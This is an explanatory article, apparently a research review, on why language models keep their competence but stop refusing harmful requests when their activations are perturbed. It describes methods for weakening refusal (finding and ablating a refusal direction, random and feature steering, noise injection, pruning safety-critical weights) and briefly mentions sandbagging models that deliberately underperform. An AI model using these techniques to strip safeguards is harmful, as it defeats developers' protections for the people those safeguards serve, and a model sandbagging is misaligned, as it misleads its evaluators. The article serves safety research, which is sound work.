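# Why language models stay competent but stop refusing when their internal states are perturbed

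## How a language model computes, refuses and is perturbed

Companies that build chat models train them to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. Refusal is easier to disrupt than the model's general ability. Researchers can alter the numbers a model computes while it processes a request, using random noise or a vector chosen for some other purpose. The model then often still writes fluent, relevant text but answers requests it would normally refuse. A little further training can have a similar effect.

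Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give a harmless example of such a change in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They asked Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, and got an ordinary answer about flexibility, strength and back pain. When they repeated the request while adding one fixed vector to the model's internal state at one layer, it declined in good English, on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. When the corresponding component is removed instead, chat models fluently answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Changes that aren't aimed at refusal can also weaken it. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen 14B complied with 4% of harmful requests when unmodified and 42% when the experimenters pushed its internal state towards a trait they labelled "self-awareness".

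### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the text so far, the model looks up a list of numbers called the token's embedding. This list, or vector, is the starting value of the token's residual stream, to which each layer of the network adds its output. The value of the residual stream at a given layer is the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. For example, the smaller model in Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, has 7 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. The larger model has 32 billion weights, 64 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

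Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. If h is a token's activation at the start of a layer, the layer computes

a = h + Attention(h, activations of earlier tokens)

h_next = a + MLP(a)

Both steps are additions, so a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 12 remains in the sum at every later layer unless one of those layers adds something that cancels it.

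These equations leave out normalisation. In many current models, attention and the MLP receive a rescaled copy of the activation. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Doubling every entry in the activation leaves the copy unchanged, so the size of a perturbation matters only relative to the size of the activation it is added to. Olmo 3 normalises the outputs of attention and the MLP instead of their inputs.

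After the last layer, the model converts the activation of the latest token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j, where z_i is the logit of token i. If one token's logit is two points higher than another's, that token is about 7.4 times as probable, and a four-point shift in the other's favor reverses the odds. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so the opening words of an answer become part of the input for everything that follows. An answer that begins with an apology therefore tends to continue as a refusal. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), vectors learned from harmless data weakened refusal partly by making the usual openings of a refusal less probable.

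### Pretraining and safety training

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token in a very large body of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the correct token more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model's own answers receive rewards. Safety training is the part of these later stages that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

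Safety data makes up a small part of a language model's training. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 on up to 5.93 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight chat version on example conversations took 3.4 billion, or about one token for every 1,700 in pretraining. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports the same total, including users' prompts, for a later model in the family. Of the 2,152,112 prompts in the Olmo 3 set, 110,295, or roughly 5%, concern safety. If those examples are of average length, the model saw one token of safety data in this stage for every 34,000 tokens of pretraining. This rough estimate leaves out the training on answer pairs, where about a tenth of the prompts concern safety, and an earlier round of fine-tuning on long reasoning from which the chat version started. Even all the data used after pretraining amounts to less than 1% of the pretraining data. *Operationalising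 the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the total at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, and at 37.5 billion for SmolLM3, another small open model, against 8 trillion tokens of pretraining.

Small amounts of data can teach a behaviour well. On the developers' safety tests, the 7-billion-weight chat model scored 89.5 straight after fine-tuning and 87.6 at the end of all training, while its score on mathematics problems rose from 65.1 to 87.3 over the same stages. The small proportion of data also cannot by itself explain why refusal is fragile, because the habit of answering as a helpful assistant comes largely from the same short stage and perturbed models usually keep it.

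### Steering, ablation and fine-tuning

Researchers disturb a model in two main ways while it runs, and in a third way by changing it permanently. Steering adds a fixed vector v to the activation:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the added vector. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) use a vector for refusal, so a positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative α pushes it towards complying. They add the vector at one layer, to the tokens of the request and to each token of the answer as the model writes it. Noise has the same form, but its vector is random rather than chosen.

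Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along one direction:

h' = h − (h·r)r

Here r is a vector of length 1, and h·r is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It measures how far h extends along r. Arditi and colleagues remove the component along r at every layer and every token, because if they removed it at only one layer, later layers could write it back.

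Suppose an activation is h = (2, 1, 5) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The component of h along r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 = 2. Steering with v = r and α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4, 5), which raises the component to 5. Ablation subtracts 2r and gives (0.8, −0.6, 5), which reduces the component to zero and leaves the third number unchanged because the third entry of r is zero. Steering with α = −2 would give the same result for this activation. But if an activation's component were only 0.5, steering with α = −2 would overshoot to −1.5, while ablation makes the component exactly zero for every activation.

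Steering the same h with a vector unrelated to r, such as v = (0, 0, 1), again with α = 3, gives (2, 1, 8). The component along r is still 2, but the length of the activation has grown from about 5.5 to 8.3, so after the next layer normalises it, the component along r is about a third smaller than it would be without steering. An unrelated vector can therefore, in principle, weaken a signal without pointing against it. Real activations have thousands of entries, and a random vector with that many entries is nearly always close to perpendicular to any particular direction. With 4,096 entries, its component along r is typically about one sixty-fourth of its length.

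Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The algorithm computes how the error on a set of examples would change with each weight, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error: θ' = θ − η∇L, where θ is the weights, L is the error and η is the step size. Unlike steering, which stops when the experimenter stops adding the vector, a change in the weights persists. It can alter the activations for every later input, including inputs unrelated to the examples.

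### Where a refusal direction comes from

The usual way to find r is a difference of means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and the same position (just after the request, where the answer is about to begin), average each set and subtract:

d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

If the two averages were (2.5, 1.8, 4.9) and (1.9, 1.0, 4.9), the difference would be (0.6, 0.8, 0), the r of the example above. Averaging over many requests cancels most of what is particular to each, such as its topic and length, and leaves what distinguishes the two groups. Arditi and colleagues add the vector d at its full length to induce refusal, and shrink it to length 1 for ablation. Each layer and position yields its own difference, so they test the candidates on separate requests and keep the one that controls refusal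 best with little effect on the model's other behaviour.

What such a direction represents depends on which groups are subtracted. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in their content as well as in the response they usually get, so the difference may mix recognizing harm with refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered, which removes much of the difference in content. The refusal directions in two papers may therefore be somewhat different vectors, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

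### How researchers score refusal

The most common measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered; many papers call it the attack success rate. The simplest way to decide whether the model answered is to search the text for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count everything else as compliance. Arditi and colleagues use this method but add a second score from a classifier model that detects harmful content, because a phrase search does not measure whether an answer is coherent.

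Many researchers now use a judge model, a language model that grades the answers of another. A widely used rubric for such judges is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The judge records whether the model refused (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

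(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

An answer rated 4 and 5 scores (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875. A refusal scores 0 whatever its ratings. An answer that isn't a refusal also scores 0 if it gets the lowest rating on both counts.

Souly and colleagues compared their StrongREJECT rubric and several older methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers, also on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overstated compliance by 0.48 on average, and the rubric by 0.01. The answers came from attempts to get round refusal by rewording requests, which often produced vague or incoherent text, so phrase matching may err less where answers stay fluent. The error is still large enough that a high compliance rate from phrase matching alone is weak evidence of actual compliance.

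Later studies use the rubric in different ways. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the judge receives only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) calculates the refusal rate from the yes-or-no item alone and instructs the judge to count an answer with no relevant content as a refusal. This last convention is important in perturbation experiments, where heavy noise can reduce a model to gibberish. Phrase matching would count that output as compliance because it contains no apology, and the judge would count it as refusal because it contains nothing relevant, but neither label describes a model that has broken down.

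### How researchers score competence

For that reason, a study of refusal under perturbation also needs to measure whether the model still works. One option is to have a judge model rate the coherence of each answer. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) used coherence ratings alongside refusal ratings and found that removing three or more directions at once began to damage coherence in a small Qwen model. Coherence ratings detect garbled text but can miss errors in a fluent answer.

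Tests with known answers fill that gap. MMLU-Pro, by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects from law to physics. Most have ten options, and the model works through each question in writing before it chooses. If the scoring program can't find a choice, it picks an option at random, so a model that produces only noise scores about 10% rather than zero. Wang and colleagues also tried 24 ways of phrasing the prompt and found that scores varied by about 2%, so a drop of a point or two after a perturbation is weak evidence of damage. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, tests reasoning over several steps. It is a fairly demanding check because a mistake in one step usually makes the final answer wrong. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) uses it together with MMLU-Pro.

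Nearly all of these tests consist of harmless questions, so a perturbed model that keeps its MMLU-Pro score and complies with more harmful requests may still answer those requests inaccurately. Souly and colleagues found that rewording a request to get past refusal tends to make a model less capable. Determining whether changes to activations also reduce capability requires measuring both refusal and competence on the same perturbed model.

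### Three explanations

Researchers have offered three explanations for why refusal fails before competence does, and more than one may be true. The small-mechanism explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the model's computation, such as one direction in its activations or the first few tokens of its answer, so disrupting that part leaves most other abilities intact. The coverage explanation is that safety training teaches refusal on a narrow range of inputs, and the model does not learn to refuse when its activations are off-distribution, meaning unlike any it produced during training. The redundancy explanation is that pretraining stores competence in many overlapping forms, so later layers can compensate for damage to earlier ones, while refusal has much less redundancy.

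## What noise in the hidden states does to refusal and to competence

All three explanations are based on the assumption that refusal fails while competence holds. Noise is the clearest test of that assumption because nobody chose its direction to affect refusal. If adding random noise to a model's activations stops it from refusing before impairing its other abilities, the cause must be how the model works rather than a carefully chosen vector.

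### Random vectors and vectors for harmless concepts

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can break refusal by accident. They drew 1,000 random directions and added each one, as a fixed vector at one layer, while a chat model answered 100 harmful requests from ten categories, for a total of 100,000 answers per model. Their main test used three models of seven or eight billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not change an answer.

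The length of the added vectors was a large fraction of the average activation length at that layer. To keep the models usable, the experimenters chose strengths that did not much lower scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell by less than 1%.

At that strength, Llama complied with harmful requests 4.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 3.8%. The paper's headline range of 1–13% is wider because it covers different models and kinds of request. The 13% matches Llama's rate on requests about fraud and deception, while its rate on two other categories was 0.1%. Earlier reports of this work often quote 2–27%, from the preprint's first version in 2025. The group revised the range in February 2026.

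The compliance rate also depends on the strength of the noise, and size alone does not protect a model. In a separate test, the experimenters tuned the strength for each model to get as much compliance as possible, and random vectors made the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 comply about a quarter of the time.

Korznikov and colleagues then tried vectors that represent concepts. They took these from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Many of these vectors, called features, are active mainly when the text concerns one recognisable concept, such as programming in Python. Adding such a feature to the activations steers the model towards that concept.

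Of 1,000 features tested on Llama 3.1 8B, 817 led the model to comply with at least one of the 100 requests, and 353 with at least five. The most effective feature, which represents modal verbs that express possibility, led it to comply with 35. Others near the top represent brand identity and offering a list of options. None of these concepts has an obvious link to harm, so a developer who checked only a feature's description would have no reason to expect it to weaken refusal.

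On average, features such as the one for brand identity weakened refusal no more than random vectors did. Both had an overall compliance rate of 4.6% on the 100 requests, and 387 of the 1,000 random vectors reached the mark of five requests, compared with 353 features. The paper also reports that features raise compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors do, but that comparison uses a single request. The difference disappears over the full set, although the two tests don't match exactly because they used different layers.

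### Noise at one layer at a time

*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Eskandari Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) reports that adding Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the activations of several open models raised harmful outputs by up to 27%. Chain-of-thought reasoning, the working that a model writes out before its final answer, stayed largely intact.

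The largest comparison across models comes from Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*. They put 100 harmful requests to 12 open models and injected Gaussian noise at one layer while the model wrote its answer, then repeated this for every layer. The models have between 28 and 80 layers each, so this produced 43,200 perturbed answers in all. They rescaled the noise so that its values had the same mean and spread as the activation's, which made the noise vector about as long as the activation. The two vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their sum is about √2 times as long as either one, and normalisation then reduces the original signal to about 71% of its former strength.

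They report three rates for each model: the harmful-compliance rate without noise, the rate at the single layer where noise did most damage, and an "any layer" rate, which counts a request if noise at even one layer produced a harmful answer. These are the results for the eight models that are not reasoning models:

| Model | No noise | Worst single layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 46% | 59% | 96% |
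| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 26% | 63% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 49% | 66% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chat | 11% | 33% | 77% |

The four reasoning models follow the same pattern. Three of them already gave harmful answers to more than 40% of the requests without noise, so there were fewer refusals for noise to remove. The fourth gave harmful answers to 7% of the requests without noise and 43% with noise at the layer where it had the worst effect.

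The any-layer rate is high partly because it gives each request about thirty chances to fail. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. If noise at each layer had an independent 8% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 1 − 0.92³² = 93%, about the same as the 92% in the table. The chances are not independent, because a request that fails at one layer tends to fail at many others, but the calculation shows how a modest effect at each layer can produce a very high any-layer rate. On a set of Arabic requests, the same Llama model gave harmful answers 32% of the time without noise and 36% with noise at the worst layer, while the any-layer rate was 97%.

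Errors by the judge model accumulate in the same way. Gu and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, and two other judges did worse. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, independently at each of 32 layers, those mistakes alone would produce an any-layer rate of 81%. The worst-layer rate is a better measure, but random error still inflates it to a lesser degree because it is the highest of about thirty measurements.

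The rate also depends on the particular noise drawn. When the experimenters repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with three different draws, the chat model's worst-layer rate was 42%, 56% and 65%. The table shows the lowest of the three.

### Base models under the same noise

A base model has had no safety training, so it is a useful control. If noise works by undoing safety training, it should have little effect on a base model and should raise the chat model's rate towards the base model's. Gu and colleagues conclude that noise does bring the two models in each pair much closer together.

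Their numbers only partly support this. The any-layer rates are close within each pair, but most are also close to 100%, which leaves little room for a difference. At the worst single layer, the gap between base and chat shrank from 34 points to 12 for the smallest Llama and from 31 to 24 for Llama 3.1 8B, but grew from 15 to 20 for Qwen. The other draws of noise strengthen the case for Llama 3.1 8B. Across all three draws, the base model averaged 60% and the chat model 54%, and in one draw the chat model did worse than the base model.

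Noise also raised the rate of harmful answers in the base models, by 13, 37 and 17 points, compared with 35, 32 and 24 in their chat versions. Some of the rise in the base models probably comes from picking the layer with the highest rate. If noise changed which requests got a harmful answer but not the average rate, the highest rate among 28 layers could still be up to 10 points above that average. This could account for most of the 13 points in the smallest Llama but not for Qwen's 37. Base models also decline some requests, perhaps because their pretraining text contains refusals, and noise may disrupt those refusals too.

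Noise roughly quadrupled the small Llama chat model's harmful-compliance rate, while the base model's rate rose by less than a third. This is the clearest sign that noise weakens safety training itself, though the Qwen results show no such sign. On this evidence, noise removes part of what safety training added, but it also makes harmful answers more common for reasons unrelated to safety training.

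The two large studies report very different rates of harmful responses for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Gu and colleagues found 42%, while Korznikov and colleagues found 4.6%. Part of the gap comes from the perturbation, because Gu and colleagues used stronger noise and reported the worst layer, while Korznikov and colleagues averaged over 1,000 vectors at one layer. The requests, the judges or both must also differ in how easily they yield a harmful verdict, because the rate without any perturbation was already 18% in Gu's study but 0% in Korznikov's. The 0% baseline makes the 4.6% easier to interpret, since nearly all of it must come from the added vectors.

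### Does competence survive the same noise?

Both groups told their judges to count incoherent output as safe. This is sensible for measuring danger, because incoherent output doesn't help anyone do harm. But it means that every answer counted as harmful compliance is coherent by definition, so the coherence of those answers is not evidence that the model stayed competent.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 perturbed answers are coherent and harmful, a compliance rate of 5%. The other 950 might be 900 refusals and 50 pieces of gibberish, or 500 refusals and 450 pieces of gibberish. In the second case, noise would have produced gibberish nine times as often as a usable harmful answer, so it would be wrong to describe the model as competent but no longer refusing. Counting refusals, compliant answers and gibberish separately would distinguish the two cases.

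The judges' accuracy is less of a concern for the lower set of figures. Korznikov and colleagues had people check 100 answers that their judge had labelled harmful, one for each request, and found six mistakes. This check limits how much the judge could have overstated compliance, but it doesn't show how many harmful answers the judge missed, because it covered only answers labelled harmful.

Strong enough noise destroys competence. The Falcon model's compliance on one test request peaked at 3% and then fell as the vectors grew longer, because its answers turned into nonsense. When Gu and colleagues skipped the rescaling step, Llama 3.1 8B produced strings of repeated words. Noise in the weights has a similar effect. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* reports that the performance of ordinary models falls predictably as the noise gets stronger. In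 sandbagging models, which deliberately do worse than they can, noise helped to expose the hidden ability, so refusal may not be the only learned restraint that noise removes more easily than the ability it restrains. The claim to test is that refusal begins to fail at lower noise strengths than competence does.

At the noise strength that produced 4.6% compliance in Llama 3.1 8B, its MMLU score fell by less than 1%. This is evidence that some range of noise strengths weakens refusal while leaving competence mostly intact. The model reached 18% compliance on one request at a much greater strength, but that strength is well outside the range in which its MMLU score held up, so the 18% figure is not evidence that noise affects refusal more than competence.

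Gu and colleagues measured competence under noise only through perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, each token was as uncertain as a draw from four equally likely options. Noise raised the perplexity of the Qwen chat model's answers from 4.0 to 7.8, which suggests that the text was somewhat odd but not broken. The Llama chat model's average was 886 even without noise, far too high for normal prose, and fell to 702 with noise. A few extreme answers can dominate such an average, so the Llama figures are a poor measure of fluency. Gu and colleagues also tested mathematics and common sense, but only in models given extra training to resist noise, and without adding noise to their activations.

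Even the MMLU comparison is not quite equal, because refusal started at 100%, so any change lowered it, while a test score can move both ways. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and noise makes four right answers wrong and three wrong answers right, seven answers have changed but the score drops by only one point. A net fall of less than 1% could therefore hide a share of altered answers as large as the share of altered refusals. Researchers could settle this by reporting how many individual answers changed, alongside the total score.

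Shahani and colleagues' finding about reasoning is harder to attribute to gains offsetting losses, because a chance error in the middle of a chain of reasoning usually leads to a wrong result and only rarely to a right one. Together with the MMLU result, this finding is fair evidence that the asymmetry is real for moderate noise in models of this size. The asymmetry is also modest. At the noise strength that left Llama's MMLU score nearly intact, the model still refused, or at least gave nothing harmful, about 95% of the time.

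### Are the harmful answers any good?

A good score on MMLU's harmless questions does not show that the harmful answers are accurate. The judges in these experiments assess only whether an answer is relevant and contains harmful material, and neither group scored the accuracy of the harmful answers that noise produced.

Accuracy can drop when something other than noise makes refusal fail. Souly and colleagues found, for example, that reworded requests make a model less capable. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. When refusal failed, the models' answers were often less accurate than their normal ones.

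Noise may not cause the same losses. When a request comes in a strange form, the model must also work out what the user wants, which could lower accuracy by itself. Noise might do less damage because it leaves the wording unchanged, or more because it disturbs the computation directly. Researchers could test this by adding noise to the activations of a model that refuses harmless questions and scoring the answers it gives when it doesn't refuse.

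Changing refusal can also affect more than knowledge and reasoning. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark from 2026, measures how steering one behaviour affects others. It covers nine areas, including bias, hallucination, social behaviour and moral judgement, and tests three small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Steering a model away from refusal often changed its results on commonsense morality, by up to 26%. The side effects varied with the steering method, the model and the behaviour, and followed no clear pattern.

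These were deliberate attempts to steer refusal, so the figures don't show what random noise would do. But they suggest that the model changes in other ways besides losing its refusals. It may retain its factual knowledge but give different answers about right and wrong, and a test such as MMLU would detect little of that change.

### Refusal as a choice with a narrow margin

The simplest explanation for why noise disrupts refusal more than competence requires no special mechanism for refusal. At the start of an answer, the model in effect makes a single choice to refuse or comply, and the opening it picks shapes everything after it. Fluent writing tolerates more noise because many different words would work at most points in a text.

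Say that the margin is the logit of a refusing opening minus the logit of a complying one. If the margin is 2, a model that always takes the most probable token refuses every time. Now add noise which, once it has passed through the remaining layers, changes the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. The model complies whenever the noise lowers the margin by more than 2, that is, by more than one standard deviation. For a bell curve the probability of this is about 16%. Wider margins give much more protection:

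| Margin (noise with standard deviation 2) | Chance that the choice flips |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 4 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.13% |

The steepness of this relation could explain why noise makes models comply with some kinds of request much more often than others. In Korznikov and colleagues' results for Llama, the compliance rate was 13% for requests about fraud and deception and 0.1% for the most resistant categories. With noise of the same size, margins of about 2.3 and 6.2 would produce those rates, so a less than threefold difference in margin can produce a 130-fold difference in compliance. These margins are calculated from the compliance rates, so they illustrate the explanation but do not test it.

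Steering with a non-random vector can also move the average. *Steering Externalities* found that vectors learned from harmless data shift the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones, which narrows the margin before any noise is added. If steering lowered a margin from 2 to 1, the same noise would flip the choice almost twice as often.

Tests of unperturbed models also provide evidence that refusals have narrow margins. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four chat models 20 times each, changing only the random seed and the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. For 18% to 28% of the requests, the model refused in some runs and complied in others.

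A request with only a 1% chance of compliance in each run has an 18% chance of at least one change in 20 runs, so the result doesn't show that a quarter of all refusals are near the point of balance. It could come from a minority of very uncertain refusals or from a small uncertainty in nearly all of them. Both explanations fit the idea that refusal often has only a fairly modest lead over compliance.

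The margin explanation also predicts that disturbances should work in both directions, so a model that was about to comply by a narrow margin should sometimes refuse instead. *Can Typos Cause Harm?* found that small errors in the wording of harmful requests sometimes turned unsafe answers into refusals. Random vectors should do the same, and should also make models refuse some harmless requests. The two large noise studies report refusal only for harmful requests, so they don't test this prediction. If noise nearly always pushed models towards compliance, even on requests equally close to the threshold for refusal on either side, a simple margin could not be the whole explanation.

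Gu and colleagues found that in four models, noise lowered the probability of the answer each model gave without noise, which they describe as a collapse of confidence in refusing. This seems to support the account more directly, but noise would make almost any particular text less probable, and the effect appeared in base models as well as chat models. It would be evidence of a special weakness in refusal only if answers to harmless requests lost less of their probability under the same noise.

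The other half of the account concerns fluency, and it too can be put in numbers. Suppose that ten next words would all be acceptable, and each leads the best unacceptable word by 2 logits. Independent noise on all eleven logits, strong enough to flip a choice between two words 16% of the time, puts the unacceptable word on top only about 0.5% of the time, because it now has to beat all ten. In an answer of 200 words this would mean roughly one misplaced word, which few judges would call incoherent. One flip at the start of a refusal changes the whole answer. (A real vocabulary holds thousands of unacceptable words, so the true figure depends on how far behind most of them are.)

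### What a narrow margin leaves unexplained

Korznikov and colleagues found almost no nesting among the sets of requests that different vectors unlock. A vector that worked on one category of request was usually little better than average on another, and vectors that worked on the most resistant categories were only slightly more likely to work on easier ones. These results don't fit well with the idea that an added vector shifts the margin by the same amount for every request. If it did, a vector that flipped a firmly refused request would also flip all those with narrower margins, and the sets would nest inside one another.

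Some feature vectors are much more effective than others, so they do not act like identical doses of noise. If every vector had the average 4.6% chance of unlocking each request, one that unlocked 35 of 100 would be almost impossible in a sample of 1,000 vectors. Whether a vector unlocks a request also depends on the request. Adding up shifts along a single direction cannot reproduce this pattern, and the most effective vectors are nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

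Refusal also depends on more than a single early choice. When the experimenters steered Llama with the brand-identity feature through a public steering service, some answers opened with a disclaimer and then complied, while others presented the harmful material as fiction. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, harmful-compliance rates rose as answers grew from 20 tokens to 100. Part of that rise may be because a longer answer gives the judge more to find. But their noise acted on every new token, so it also gave the model repeated chances to stop refusing. If the first few words had settled whether the model refused, answer length should have mattered less.

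The effect of noise also depends on the layer where it is added. Random vectors reduced refusal much less in late layers than in early and middle ones. Few layers remain to correct late noise before the margin appears at the output, so its weak effect suggests that the model has largely determined whether to refuse by then and represents the decision in a form that noise of this size seldom overturns. The vulnerable step would then be earlier, when the model identifies the request as harmful or turns that judgement into a decision to refuse. The pattern is not universal, since the layer where noise did the most damage in Gu and colleagues' tests varied between models and was late in the Qwen base model.

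Reasoning is the hardest case for this account. At most points in an essay, many words will do, but at the critical steps of a mathematics problem only one number is right. If a solution had ten such steps, each with the same margin of 2 and the same noise as the refusal above, only about 18% of solutions would stay correct. Yet Shahani and colleagues found reasoning largely intact. The account can hold only if the margins at those steps are far wider than the margin of a refusal, and it doesn't explain why training would make them so.

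## The view that refusal depends on a small part of the network

A narrow margin could explain why noise turns a refusal into an answer, but the small-mechanism explanation also offers a reason why training leaves refusal with less margin than a step in a calculation. Pretraining text contains harmful instructions, discussions of why they are harmful, and people politely declining requests, so a base model can already produce all three. Safety training only has to connect recognizing harm to declining. On this view, refusal depends on a small mechanism added to a network that can already answer. A little damage can disable that mechanism, and the answers that follow are competent because the rest of the network is unchanged.

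In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. Safety training strongly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so they measured the average logit difference there between several refusing openings, such as "Sorry", and several complying ones, such as "Sure". This difference, which they call the logit gap, was about 4 in the base model and about 16 in the chat model, so training strengthened a tendency that already existed. The clearest weight changes were all in attention, and none were in the 50 neurons (individual units inside an MLP) that mattered most for refusal. This suggests that training sent new signals through existing neurons. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that some neurons involved in refusal already exist in base models, and that safety training mainly changes when they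 become active.

### One direction in 13 models

The view that refusal depends on a small part of the network comes mainly from Arditi and colleagues, who tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model, removing the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and the answers often contained harmful content, according to a classifier. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Together, these results show that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models.

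The models mostly kept their ordinary abilities after the removal. In all but Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, which left 11 models, any changes in scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics were small enough to be chance. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell consistently. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which chat models sometimes decline to discuss, so the test may partly measure something close to refusal.

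The losses in competence are small partly because, when choosing each direction, Arditi and colleagues discarded candidates that changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests. Their result shows that refusal can be removed in these models with little loss of competence, but not that every change that disrupts refusal will leave competence intact.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, removed the refusal direction from the output of every attention and MLP component before a chosen layer. Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model lost less than two points on MMLU and GSM8K, but Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini lost 22 points on MMLU and 28 on GSM8K. When they restricted the removal to a little over a third of those components and about half the entries of the direction, Phi-4 Mini lost at most two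 points, and most of the effect on refusal remained. In that model, competence and refusal appear to depend on the same direction but in different components.

General benchmarks measure little of what models know about the subjects they refuse to discuss. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) covers some of these subjects with multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics. Removing the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged, so the direction doesn't seem to carry knowledge of those topics. The noise experiments never scored the accuracy of harmful answers, and this result only partly fills that gap because choosing a letter is much easier than writing several accurate paragraphs.

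### Weights that serve safety alone

If refusal depends on a small part of the network, some weights should matter for refusing and for little else. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched for such weights in two Llama 2 chat models. They estimated how much the model's error on a set of examples would change if each weight were set to zero. To do this, they multiplied the size of the weight by the gradient of the error, so the estimate for a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 0.5 is 0.1.

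Wei and colleagues calculated each weight's importance on refusals of harmful requests and on good answers to ordinary ones. They called a weight safety-critical if it ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Removing these weights, less than 3% of the total, raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90%. They also broke each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, called ranks, and found that about 2.5% of the ranks were safety-critical in the same sense.

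The experimenters had to exclude the weights that ordinary answers need. When they removed the weights that ranked highest for refusals without this exclusion, average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Random guessing would score about 0.375 on these tests, whose questions have two or four options, so the model had lost nearly all the ability they measure. Refusing a request takes most of the same abilities as answering it, including understanding what the user wants and writing a sentence, so only the part of the network used solely for refusal is small.

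Even the careful removal sometimes hurt accuracy noticeably. Wei and colleagues describe accuracy as largely preserved when it stays above 0.5, but a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would remove almost two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Removing ranks gave a cleaner result, with 71% compliance and accuracy still at 0.58. The part of the network that refusal depends on is also small only in proportion, since 3% of a model with 7 billion weights is about 200 million weights.

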